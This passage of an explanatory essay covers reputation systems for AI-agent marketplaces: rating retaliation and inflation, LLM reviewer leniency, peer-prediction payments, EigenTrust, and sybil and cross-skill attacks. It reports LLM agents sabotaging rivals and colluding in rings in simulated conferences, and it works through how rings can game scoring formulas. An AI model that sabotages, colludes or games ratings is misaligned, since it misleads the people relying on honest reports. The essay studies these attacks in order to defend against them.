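Until 2007, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions made under this system in seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%.

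The order of the ratings suggests why. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. If the ratings matched only because a botched sale annoyed both sides, the correlation would be much the same whoever rated first. When sellers gave a negative rating, the median delay was less than a day after a negative rating from the buyer and three days after a positive one.

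Sellers answered a negative rating with one of their own 47% of the time. If a bad rating costs the research agent $2 in lost work, an honest complaint at that rate of retaliation costs it 94 cents on average. Retaliation was rare, at under 1.2% of the cases in which both sides rated, because many buyers avoided provoking it by keeping quiet or waiting for the seller to rate first. Two-thirds of rated users had a perfect record, although an earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions.

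eBay considered two remedies. One was to hide both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or a deadline had passed. RentACoder, a market for programming work, had made this change in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The other was to keep the open ratings and add a second one that only buyers could give and sellers couldn't trace.

Bolton and colleagues tested both in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. Buyers couldn't cheat, so any negative rating from a seller had to be retaliation.

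| | Open ratings | Hidden until both rate | Open, plus a one-way rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open ratings | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score much better evidence of good work, but hiding the ratings greatly reduced participation. Ratings are a public good, and people leave them partly because they hope to get one back.

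eBay chose the one-way rating. It asked buyers four detailed questions and published only averages, once a seller had at least ten answers. Some buyers then told the two systems different things. Of those who gave the lowest detailed rating, about 15% still rated the seller positively in the open, and sellers retaliated against these buyers only 0.4% of the time.

### Ratings that rise without better work

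Protecting reviewers from retaliation does not always make them candid. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market that hid ratings until both sides had submitted them or 14 days had passed. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of jobs rated a perfect five stars still rose from 33% to 85%, and the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85.

Ratings might have risen because the work improved, so the researchers looked for a measure of satisfaction less likely to inflate. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. By this estimate, more than half of the rise in ratings came from laxer standards. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

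For several months the market also asked employers a private question about each worker and promised not to share the answers. Private scores fell over that period while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% publicly gave the worker more than four stars.

The market then began to publish the private scores, averaged over batches of jobs so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, though the written comments changed little. Fear of revenge doesn't explain the rise well, since workers still couldn't identify a critic. Filippas and colleagues concluded that employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. This reluctance reinforces itself, because as bad ratings become rarer, each one does more harm and reviewers become less willing to give it.

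Average ratings also rose in all four of the other marketplaces studied. A platform for agents could compensate by comparing each rating with the reviewer's other ratings, so that five stars from a reviewer who gives everyone five stars would count for little.

### When language models write the reports

Agents might inflate ratings even where nobody can retaliate, because language models learn from human writing and companies train them to be agreeable. The evidence that they do is mixed.

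In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, chose whether to join an energy-saving scheme and gossiped about each other. Over five runs, a program that classifies tone rated about 90% of the gossip as positive. The researchers contrast this with humans, who gossip more readily about bad behaviour. But 85% of the agents were in the scheme by the end, so most of them may have deserved the praise.

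In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents playing investment games did criticise each other. They were told to maximise their own reward, and each could post a permanent public message about its partner after every round. Negative gossip gradually drove persistent cheats out of the community, and agents checked messages against their own experience to filter out false ones. Neither experiment measured how often an agent withheld a deserved complaint because of how its partner might reply.

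Reviews of scientific papers offer larger samples. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human reviews with 9,000 that a detector attributed to language models, all from ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The average score was 4.43 in the machine reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. Reviewers who delegate to a model may differ from those who don't, but *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoided this problem by generating reviews directly, and still found substantially higher scores than humans gave. The generated scores were also closer together, so they separated good papers from weak ones less well.

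Newer models may be less generous. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. The OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as humans did, but scored papers chosen for talks lower than humans did. All three models used a narrower range of scores than the humans did. The wording of reviews also varies widely between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans.

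It is less clear whether models favour other models' work. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found no special leniency towards papers that people had written with a model's help. But *LLM-REVal* (2025) tested papers written by models, which is closer to agents reviewing agents. It found that model reviewers scored these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched human papers. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the model's paper 33% of the time.

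The operator's instructions can matter more than any of these tendencies. *Gen-Review* (2025) prompted a model to write positive reviews, and it almost always gave an 8 or a 9 out of 10. When prompted for negative reviews, it mostly gave a 4. An operator can therefore get a lenient reviewer by adding just one line to the prompt. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) points out that writing a favourable review that convinces other reviewers used to be the only step in trading favours that took much effort, and that language models have made it easy.

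Even an honest complaint may not reach the next buyer. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and agents they use. They tested whether a search by task would find the tool that an agent had used for it. The tool appeared in the first five results only 34% of the time if its reviews were mostly negative, compared with 72% otherwise, because reports of failure resemble task descriptions less closely than other reports do. An agent therefore can't infer from a lack of warnings that a tool is safe.

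### Paying reviewers by comparing their reports

A platform can reward reviewers for honest reports, but it often can't check whether a report is honest. *Peer prediction* methods instead reward each reviewer according to how its report relates to another reviewer's report on the same work.

The simplest version pays reviewers for agreeing, and it fails because they can earn more by always saying "good" than by reporting honestly. Suppose 80% of jobs are good, and each reviewer independently judges a job correctly 90% of the time. Two honest reviewers both say "good" on 65% of jobs (0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1²) and both say "bad" on 17%, so they agree on 82%. At $1 for each agreement, they earn an average of 82 cents a job. If both always say "good", they earn $1 a job.

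Reviewers may misreport even without coordinating. If 95% of jobs are good, a reviewer that judges a job bad is probably mistaken, and should expect an honest partner to rate the same job good 64% of the time. It earns more by reporting "good" too, because that is more likely to match its partner's report.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser improved on this in 2005 by treating each report as a prediction. In the first example, a reviewer usually has a 26% chance of saying "bad", which rises to 65% if another reviewer has honestly called the same job bad. The method pays a reviewer more when the prediction implied by its report fits what the other reviewer says. A reviewer then earns the most by being honest, as long as the others are honest too. But as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes, reviewers who ignore the work and agree on a fixed answer can earn at least as much.

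In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that keeps reviewers from profiting by always giving the same answer. It pays two reviewers for agreeing about the same job and subtracts their rate of agreement across different jobs, where any match must come from chance or habit. Honest reviewers would match across different jobs 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), which leaves them 20 cents. Reviewers who always say "good" earn nothing, because they match as often across different jobs as they do on the same one.

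| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same job | Agreement across different jobs | Pay per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 82% | 62% | $0.20 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 82% | 62% | $0.20 |
| Praise allies and condemn everyone else | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The last row assumes that allies do half the jobs. Its strategy ignores quality but earns two and a half times as much as honesty, so the platform would be paying a ring to promote its members. The strategy beats honesty whenever allies do between about 12% and 88% of the jobs. It works because the rule rewards any information that two reviewers share, including whether a seller is an ally. Two honest reviewers running on the same model could profit the same way by accident, for instance if both mistake long reports for good ones.

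Pairing reviewers at random helps. If the allies' work is no better or worse than anyone else's, a ring member's reports are unrelated to quality, so it earns nothing on average when paired with an honest stranger. Unless the ring makes up more than about 29% of reviewers in this example, a member earns more from the payments by being honest, though it may still lie for the sake of the praise.

Language-model researchers use these methods mainly to evaluate and train models, treating the payment as a score. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), peer prediction resisted deceptive answers without a stronger model as judge. However, the proofs cover a single deceiver, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem, with only initial results. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different formula, based on a table of how often each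 pair of answers occurs together. Honest answers score highest when the partner is honest, but consistently swapping the labels scores just as well, as in the table above.

Such schemes are also easy to get wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an AI-assisted research workflow that was used to try to design one for honest grading. The workflow's review step rejected the design because it scored graders using a comparison unrelated to what they had seen, so a grader could do at least as well by giving everyone the same grade as by grading honestly.

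In a marketplace, the money goes to an agent's operator, so it can improve the reports only if the operator responds by changing the agent's instructions, training or model.

### Marking down a rival

When good ratings give access to something scarce, such as a top spot on a search page, a reviewer can gain by rating a competitor badly. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated scientific conferences, where authors review the papers they compete against. The conferences accept about 27% of papers. A reviewer can *sabotage* a rival by scoring its paper two levels too low, or collude by giving an ally's paper the top score. The organisers audit 1% of dishonest reviews and ban the culprits for two rounds.

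For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage only 0.7%. But sabotage weakened the overall correlation between scores and quality, which collusion left almost unchanged.

Collusion makes sabotage more worthwhile. A lone saboteur gains little, because the place it frees usually goes to someone else. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to get the place and two of them are the saboteur's, its chance is 2%. If a ring of five agents has two rejected papers each, the chance that someone in the ring gets the place is 10%, for the same risk of an audit.

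Rewarding agents for past scores also makes sabotage worse. In simulations without random errors, agents sabotaged 10% of the time when every author could submit the same number of papers, and the total value of accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When authors with higher past scores could submit more papers, agents sabotaged 61% of the time, and the total value fell by 13.5%.

Li and colleagues then replaced the calculating agents with language models. Each conference had 50 agents and two rings of five, and ran for ten rounds. With equal submission limits, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% for other reviewers. On Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%.

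Part of this was rational, since the researchers had told ring members to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. So they reran the conferences and told members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time, compared with 12% for non-members, and Qwen members 26%, compared with 15%. Calculating agents with the same selfish goal showed no such gap (14% for members and 17% for non-members), so the payoffs don't explain the difference in DeepSeek and Qwen.

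The setup may have encouraged the behaviour. The prompt told members that they belonged to an informal alliance, listed their allies' papers, and offered the lower score as an option. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these models choose when offered sabotage than of whether they would think of it themselves. In the DeepSeek runs, sabotage also did not make the accepted papers worse overall, but authors submitted more often when sabotage was possible, which may have offset the damage.

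*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) suggests one explanation. In its experiments, agents strongly favoured their group because of a label alone only when they had nothing to lose by it. Otherwise, they mostly copied what they had seen their group do. The conference reviewers had almost nothing to lose by sabotage, given a 1% chance of an audit. More frequent audits might therefore reduce it, but Li and colleagues didn't vary the audit rate.

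A large pool of honest reviewers also limits the harm. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave every peer the lowest possible rating. Cairn almost never misclassified an honest agent as bad while these slanderers were a minority, but it misclassified nearly every honest agent as the slanderers approached half of all raters.

### Visible or hidden, mutual or one-way, paid or unpaid

Open ratings let other agents judge the reviewer and warn buyers immediately. Hidden ratings protect critics from retaliation, but they also protect saboteurs, so the platform should still record who wrote each rating and let an auditor see it. Knowing whose work they are rating can also bias reviewers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents graded each other's answers, and the grades tracked accuracy well but shifted when the agents could see who wrote each answer.

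Revealing both ratings at the same time prevents either side from reacting to the other's, but a cheat can delay the reveal by withholding its own rating and keep selling until the deadline. On a public blockchain, both sides can first post a cryptographic fingerprint of their rating and reveal the rating later. Publishing only averages hides critics for longer if the agent has enough raters. On Ethereum, most of the agents with any clients had exactly one, so an average would reveal that client's rating.

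One-way ratings suit markets where only the seller can cheat. They remove the fear of a bad rating in return, but also the incentive to rate in the hope of getting a good one. On Amazon's German site, where ratings are effectively one-way, Bolton and colleagues estimated that buyers rated about 40% of transactions, compared with 70% on eBay. Agents can make up for this by filing reports automatically. Cairn has an add-on that uses a small model to rate each tool call, though a tool could return text meant to influence that model. Where customers can also cheat, for example by sending malicious instructions with a job, sellers need a way to report them. Keeping an agent's customer record separate from its seller record would then limit how much a retaliatory rating can hurt its sales.

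Unpaid reports are cheap, but they depend on goodwill or reciprocity. Paying a flat fee brings in more reports but doesn't make them more honest, and it encourages fake purchases made to collect the fee. Peer prediction, which pays reviewers according to how well their reports predict those of other reviewers, needs at least two independent reviewers for the same work, which most agents with a single client don't have. It works better in a pipeline, where several reviewers can see the same output and the owner can pair them at random. If the owner can find out whether a report is true, but only at some expense, they can instead recheck a random sample and penalise false reports. When a false report earns the reviewer 50 cents and the owner rechecks 5% of jobs, the penalty has to exceed $10 to make lying unprofitable on average.

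## Computing scores that a closed ring cannot raise

Counts and averages give every endorsement the same weight, so anyone who can create endorsers can manufacture a score, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found on ERC-8004. Screening endorsers and rewarding honest reports make false praise rarer, and a well-designed score limits the effect of any that still gets through.

One approach is to weight each endorsement by the trust that the endorser has earned. Since that trust depends on the endorser's own endorsers, the scores are unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations, which a computer can solve. Google's founders ranked web pages this way in 1998 with PageRank, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

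### EigenTrust step by step

The best-known version for reputation comes from file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with fake or infected files. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina showed in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* how to score every user from everyone's download history. The same method works on any endorsement graph.

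It starts by turning each agent's experience into shares. Let s_ij be the number of good dealings that agent i has had with agent j, minus the number of bad ones. Negative totals count as zero, and dividing by the sum gives the share of its trust that i places in j:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Every agent has exactly one unit of trust to divide among the others, so an agent that has had three good dealings with A and one with B gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. Two agents that endorse only each other therefore gain nothing by repeating the endorsement a million times. Dividing trust this way loses some information, because a known cheat and a stranger both get zero, and an agent that has dealt with only one partner gives that partner the whole unit even if the partner is mediocre.

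The shares form a matrix C, with a row for each endorser. An agent's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it. Kamvar and colleagues describe this as a walker moving from agent to agent, choosing the next one at random in proportion to the current agent's shares. An agent's score is the fraction of time the walker spends at that agent in the long run.

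Two agents that endorse only each other would ruin this version. Once the walker reached one of them, it could never leave, and the pair would end up with all the trust in the network. EigenTrust therefore sends the walker back to a seed from time to time. Whoever runs the scoring chooses a distribution p, which divides one unit of trust among the seeds, for instance 0.1 to each of ten founding agents. At each step the walker jumps to a seed with probability a, and otherwise follows an endorsement. The scores then satisfy

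t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where t is the list of all scores and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so that trust flows from the endorser to the endorsed. Agents that have endorsed nobody pass their trust back to the seeds. To solve the equation, a program sets t equal to p, computes the right-hand side, feeds the result back in and repeats. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The researchers also report that choosing download sources by these scores greatly reduced fake downloads, even when up to 70% of users belonged to one malicious collective.

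EigenTrust uses the same score to judge a user's files and to weight that user's ratings of others, so it assumes that users who supply good files also rate honestly. That is plausible for most people sharing music, but less safe in a market where an agent can do excellent translations and also sell its endorsements.

### What a leak is worth

This example uses a = 0.15, a common choice for PageRank, and a network of five agents. The only seed, S, has had three good dealings with A and one with B. A has dealt only with B, and B only with S. X and Y endorse each other, and nobody else endorses them.

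The equations for the last two are X = 0.85Y and Y = 0.85X. Substituting one into the other gives X = 0.7225X, which is true only if X is zero, so Y is zero too. The ring scores zero however many members it has, because the walker starts at S and no endorsement leads from S, A or B to the ring.

Now suppose X does some honest work for B, and a tenth of B's endorsements go to X.

| Agent | Score with no link to the ring | Score when B gives X a tenth of its trust |
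|---|---|---|
| S (seed) | 0.418 | 0.355 |
| A | 0.267 | 0.226 |
| B | 0.315 | 0.268 |
| X | 0 | 0.082 |
| Y | 0 | 0.070 |

The ring now holds 15% of all the trust in the network, although the amount that flows in from B is only 2.3%. To see where the rest comes from, call the inflow x. The equations become X = x + 0.85Y and Y = 0.85X, so

X = x / (1 − 0.85²) = 3.60x and Y = 0.85 × 3.60x = 3.06x.

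The two have a combined score of 6.67x. A walker who arrives at X returns to it with probability 0.85², or 72%, so it visits X 3.6 times on average before jumping back to the seed, and each visit counts towards the score.

The same total holds for a ring of any size, as long as its members endorse only each other. If T is the ring's total, then T = x + (1 − a)T, so T = x/a, which doesn't depend on the number of members. Two agents hold as much trust between them as two thousand with the same leak, so a defender should worry less about a ring's size than about who outside it has endorsed a member.

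Sending the walker back more often shrinks the multiplier. At a = 0.5, a ring holds only twice what leaks in. But trust then fades quickly with distance from the seeds. After five links only 3% is left, compared with 44% at a = 0.15, so honest agents far away score close to zero.

A ring gains the most trust when one of its members is a seed. If one of ten equal seeds endorses only other ring members, the ring holds at least 10% of all trust even if no honest agent makes a mistake. Kamvar and colleagues therefore advise choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers.

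### Why a score needs a starting point

Seeds give somebody power over the results, but a useful score cannot be sybilproof without them. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no *symmetric* score is sybilproof, except useless ones such as giving every agent the same score. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and not on which agent is which, so two agents that trade places in the graph also trade scores.

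An attacker can gain rank under any symmetric score by copying the whole network. Suppose the attacker's agent ranks below a respected agent, W. The attacker creates a fake identity for every agent and has the fakes endorse each other exactly as the real agents do. The graph now consists of two identical halves. Because a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of endorsements, it must give W and W's copy the same score, so the attacker now controls an agent that ties with W.

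An attacker may not need the many fake identities it takes to copy a whole market. According to Loiseau's university lecture course *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric score can protect its ranking even if an attacker can add only one identity.

Some designs for agents still let a closed ring raise its scores. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a proposal for infrastructure on which agents could find and pay each other, computes trust with a variant of PageRank and says that this makes manipulation by Sybil identities harder. Its formula gives each agent some base trust, which may be uniform, and in that case every agent is in effect a seed, including the fakes. Suppose base trust is uniform and 1,000 honest agents share a market with an attacker who has one main agent and 999 fakes, with no endorsements between the two groups. The attacker's group holds half of all trust. If the fakes all endorse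 the main agent and it endorses them back, the main agent alone holds 23%, about 460 times as much as the average honest agent.

The formula as printed also seems to lack the swap of rows and columns in EigenTrust's equation. Without that swap, uniform base trust gives every agent the same score, whatever the endorsements. Such scores would be sybilproof but couldn't tell agents apart.

### Value and rank

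A seed breaks the symmetry because a fake copy of it doesn't count as a seed. How much protection this gives depends on the formula, and Cheng and Friedman distinguish two goals. A score is *value-sybilproof* if adding fakes can't give any of the attacker's identities a higher score than the attacker had before. It is *rank-sybilproof* if adding fakes can't move any of those identities ahead of an agent that previously ranked above the attacker.

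EigenTrust is neither. X had an inflow of x and tripled it by adding a single partner. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) gives this attack, with one fake agent and two heavy endorsements, as an example of how to exploit PageRank even when it starts from a chosen agent. EigenTrust stops a ring that receives no trust from outside, but once some trust comes in, the ring's members can raise their scores by endorsing only one another.

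The gain comes from the walker's repeat visits, so a fairly simple repair is to count only whether each walk reaches an agent at least once before returning to a seed. X then gets credit only for the inflow, however its fakes are arranged. A program can estimate these scores by simulating many walks and recording which agents each one reaches. The repair also removes EigenTrust's incentive for an agent to endorse only those who endorse it back, because an agent's own endorsements no longer affect its score.

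Another option is *maximum flow*. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose width is the endorsement's strength, and scores an agent by how much water could reach it from the seed. An attacker can't get more water by adding pipes downstream of itself, so maximum flow is value-sybilproof. *Anduin* applies maximum flow to payments.

Stannat and colleagues say that maximum flow also protects the ranking, but Loiseau says that it doesn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the seed endorses V with strength 5 and W with strength 3, and V endorses W with strength 3. W scores 6 (3 directly and 3 through V), and V scores 5. V then creates a fake that nobody endorses, withdraws its own endorsement of W, and has the fake endorse W instead. No flow reaches the fake, so W's score falls to 3, and V takes first place with its score still at 5.

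*PathRank*, the third method in Loiseau's lectures, protects both value and rank. It scores an agent by the length of the shortest path from the seed, where a strong endorsement counts as a short step. A fake can't be closer to the seed than the attacker's own connections allow. The attacker also can't lower the score of an agent closer to the seed than itself, because the shortest path to that agent doesn't run through the attacker. But PathRank gets this protection by ignoring nearly all the evidence. An agent with endorsements from a hundred trusted customers scores no better than one with an endorsement from a single customer at the same distance.

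Even PathRank limits only the score of each identity, not the combined score of an attacker's identities. Stannat and colleagues point out that under maximum flow, an attacker can endorse a thousand fakes and give each of them a score as high as its own. No fake outscores the attacker, but if the platform offers a free trial or a line of credit to every agent above some threshold, the attacker can collect that benefit a thousand times. EigenTrust, by contrast, limits the combined score to x/a.

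| Score | Can fakes raise the attacker's own score? | Can they lift it past a higher-ranked agent? | Combined score of all the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank with uniform base trust | Yes | Yes | Grows with their number |
| EigenTrust, a = 0.15 | Yes, to 3.6 times the leak | Yes | At most 6.7 times the leak |
| EigenTrust, first visits only | No | Yes | At most 6.7 times the leak |
| Maximum flow | No | Yes | Grows with their number |
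| PathRank | No | No | Grows with their number |

I expect the method in the third row to be the most useful compromise for most agent markets, because it uses all the endorsements and limits the group as well as the individual.

### Counting the links between real and fake agents

All of these methods assume that an attacker cannot easily gain the trust of honest participants, and they fail if that is wrong. Two systems from the 2000s, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues), make this assumption explicit. Both use a social network to decide which identities to accept. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and link them to each other, but a link to an honest person requires that person to accept it. The fakes should therefore form a region with few links to the rest of the network.

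Random walks can exploit this bottleneck. In SybilGuard, every node takes a random walk along its links, and a node accepts another if their walks cross. Honest nodes' walks spread quickly through the honest region and tend to meet, while fakes' walks mostly stay among the fakes. SybilLimit uses many shorter walks and compares where they end, which lets in far fewer fakes for each link the attacker obtains.

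Suppose 5,000 honest agents have ten links each, and five of these 50,000 link ends lead to fakes. At each step, a random walk through the honest region has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing to a fake, so a 20-step walk crosses about 0.2% of the time. Adding more fakes behind those five links does not change that chance.

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other systems to find out what such systems detect in practice. They converted each system's output into a ranking of nodes from most to least trusted. One test network had two tightly knit communities of 256 nodes each, with a few links between them, and a trusted node in one community. All four systems ranked every node in the trusted node's community above every node in the other. The rankings had little else in common, and they ordered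 the nodes within each community differently.

The systems were finding the community around the seed. This identifies the honest nodes only if they all belong to that community, and in many social networks they don't. Agents that handle Portuguese tax returns may deal almost entirely with each other and have only three links to the English-speaking coding agents around the seed. A system that starts from the seed can't distinguish them from a ring with three links. EigenTrust has the same weakness, because the formula x/a applies to any group that keeps its endorsements to itself, honest or not.

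Viswanath and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get fakes ranked above honest nodes in other communities with a few links to carefully chosen nodes near the trusted one. Putting a seed in every community would help those honest nodes, but somebody first has to know which communities are real.

### Links between agents that say yes to everyone

People accept friend requests from strangers more often than they should, but doing so takes some attention. An agent may accept every connection automatically because its operator wants more business. If each of the 5,000 agents in the example accepts just one fake, the bottleneck disappears, because 5,000 of the 55,000 link ends then lead to fakes and a walk of 20 steps crosses to the fakes over 85% of the time.

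Endorsements with a direction are safer than mutual connections. A ring gains nothing by praising honest agents, since only trust flowing into the ring raises its score. But automatic ratings can send trust into the ring too. Suppose a buyer's agent gives a positive rating after every successful job and has rated 20 partners equally. A ring member does one honest job for it, perhaps for a cent, and becomes the twenty-first. The ring's total EigenTrust score then rises by 0.85 / 21 / 0.15, or 27%, of the buyer's own score. If the buyer had a hundred earlier partners, the rise would be less than 6% of its score. Well-trusted agents that have endorsed few others are therefore the most useful to an attacker, and auditors should watch them.

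Weighting endorsements by money makes such leaks more expensive. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) proposes TraceRank, which passes existing reputation from payers to the agents they pay and gives larger and more recent payments more weight. If the buyer has spent $100 elsewhere, a one-cent job earns the ring about a ten-thousandth of the buyer's trust. To get more, the ring has to win real business from a customer with a reputation. Payments among its own members don't help. Similarly, *AgentValve* (2026) notes that fake agents can't increase the capacity that honest agents extend to their region.

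A ring member that does good work for real customers deserves a good score, but it does damage when it uses that score to vouch for partners who do bad work. A platform can reduce this damage by scoring each agent separately as an endorser, based on how well the agents it recommended later performed for others. Ratings that an agent files automatically could count towards the seller's own record without giving the seller any power to vouch for others.

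### Who picks the seeds, and how newcomers get in

Kamvar and colleagues suggested using the first few members of a network as seeds, because people who built a network have little reason to destroy it. They left other ways of choosing seeds to future research. But the founders of a commercial marketplace may well own some of the agents that compete there. Even honest founders favour the agents they know, and those agents' partners, over equally good ones elsewhere.

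TraceRank starts from reputations that somebody has already computed for blockchain addresses. Whoever computes them has much the same power as a curator, although TraceRank's designers say that it works without privileged curators. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that such dependence on a trusted party is unavoidable, because no reputation system can be generalisable, do without trusted parties and resist Sybil identities all at once.

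Each buyer can use its own past partners as seeds, so that no single party sets the scores for everyone, though a new buyer has no past partners and must use someone else's list. A platform can also combine seeds from several independent organisations. If every agent has endorsed at least one other, the combined EigenTrust score is the average of the scores computed from each seed alone, so an auditor can check how much each seed contributes. If an agent gets nearly all its trust from one seed out of ten, the agent may serve a niche that only this seed knows, or the seed may be corrupt.

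Seeds can also stay secret, which makes it harder for attackers to aim links at them. In EigenTrust, only the seeds themselves need to know who they are, and in simulations they rarely had the highest scores, so attackers couldn't easily identify them by their scores. But secrecy also keeps agents with low scores from finding out whose judgement put them there, and a marketplace that owns its seeds has an obvious motive to hide them. Showing the list to an outside auditor would preserve most of the protection against attackers.

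A newcomer with no endorsements scores zero, just like a closed ring. Kamvar and colleagues intended this to deter whitewashing, but if buyers hire only agents with positive scores, honest newcomers have no way to earn a first endorsement. The platform could reserve some small jobs for agents with no score and choose among them at random. If each identity gets one entry in the draw, an attacker with 990 fakes among 1,000 newcomers will get about 99% of the jobs, so the platform has to give each operator one entry instead. Alternatively, a seed can set test jobs and endorse whoever passes. This costs the platform money, but it lets honest newcomers earn a first endorsement without knowing anyone.

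### When a record in one skill counts for another

Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each type of work. *TrustFlow* (2026) similarly gives each agent a score in each of several areas of expertise, and adjusts how much trust an interaction passes on based on its topic. But splitting the record leaves little evidence for each skill, so designers may be tempted to fill the gaps with evidence from related skills.

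*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examines when this helps and how an attacker can abuse it. The paper uses published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents ran on models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and had all attempted the same 168 tasks. One agent did best on phone tasks, another on payments and another on music.

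Giving every task to the agent with the best overall record would have completed 48.8% of them, and choosing the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same tasks to pick the best agents and to score them, with only about 24 tasks per app.

To fill gaps, they count each result in a related skill as a fraction β of a direct one. If an agent has n direct results with success rate s, and m related results with success rate r, its estimated success rate is

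(ns + βmr) / (n + βm).

If β = 0.1 and an agent has succeeded at one of two phone tasks and all 20 note-taking tasks, the note-taking tasks count as two extra successes. The agent's estimated success rate on phone tasks then rises from 50% to (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 75%.

In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing between skills helped most when the agents differed greatly, the skills were closely related and each agent had only one result per skill. In that case, the average gap in ability between the chosen agent and the best one fell from 0.176 to 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1. Borrowing added almost nothing when there were plenty of direct results, and it made the choices slightly worse when the skills were unrelated.

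The attack exploits agents with no direct results. If n is zero, the formula reduces to βmr/βm, which is r. An agent that has completed one note-taking task and never used a phone therefore gets an estimate of 100% for phone tasks. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data, it won the phone tasks and the gap rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks doesn't help, because one is enough, and neither does lowering β, because it cancels out. Setting β from the data also fails, because honest agents' success at note-taking and phone tasks has a correlation of 0.86, which supports using one to estimate the other.

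The attack can also mislead whoever evaluates the system, because the attacker's perfect record makes it look like the best agent overall. Including the attacker in one comparison changed the apparent benefit of choosing agents by skill from +0.19 to −0.06, so an owner who relied on that result would give up skill-specific scores.

The only defence that worked was to borrow nothing for an agent with no direct results. This reduced the attacker's gain to zero, but the attacker can get around it by attempting a phone task and failing. With one failure and 64 successful note-taking tasks, its estimate is 6.4/7.4, or 86%, which was enough to win again. With two failures, the attack didn't succeed within the researchers' limit of 64 note-taking tasks, but 128 would have been enough, because doubling both the failures and the successes leaves the estimate unchanged. Xia and Wang call the cost steep,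 but at half a cent a task, 64 tasks cost 32 cents.

A stronger defence, which they didn't test, would add one imaginary failure to every agent's record in each skill and count all borrowed results together as at most one direct result. An agent with a perfect record in notes and no phone tasks would get an estimate for phone tasks of at most 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, however many notes it had taken. An honest agent with 24 successful phone tasks and no borrowed results would drop only from 100% to 96%.

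In AppWorld, a program checked every result, so the attacker at least had to take some notes. When the record consists of ratings from other agents, a ring can also supply the related experience. The limit on borrowing must therefore be combined with a score that gives the ring's ratings little weight.

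## Limiting the money an endorsement can put at risk

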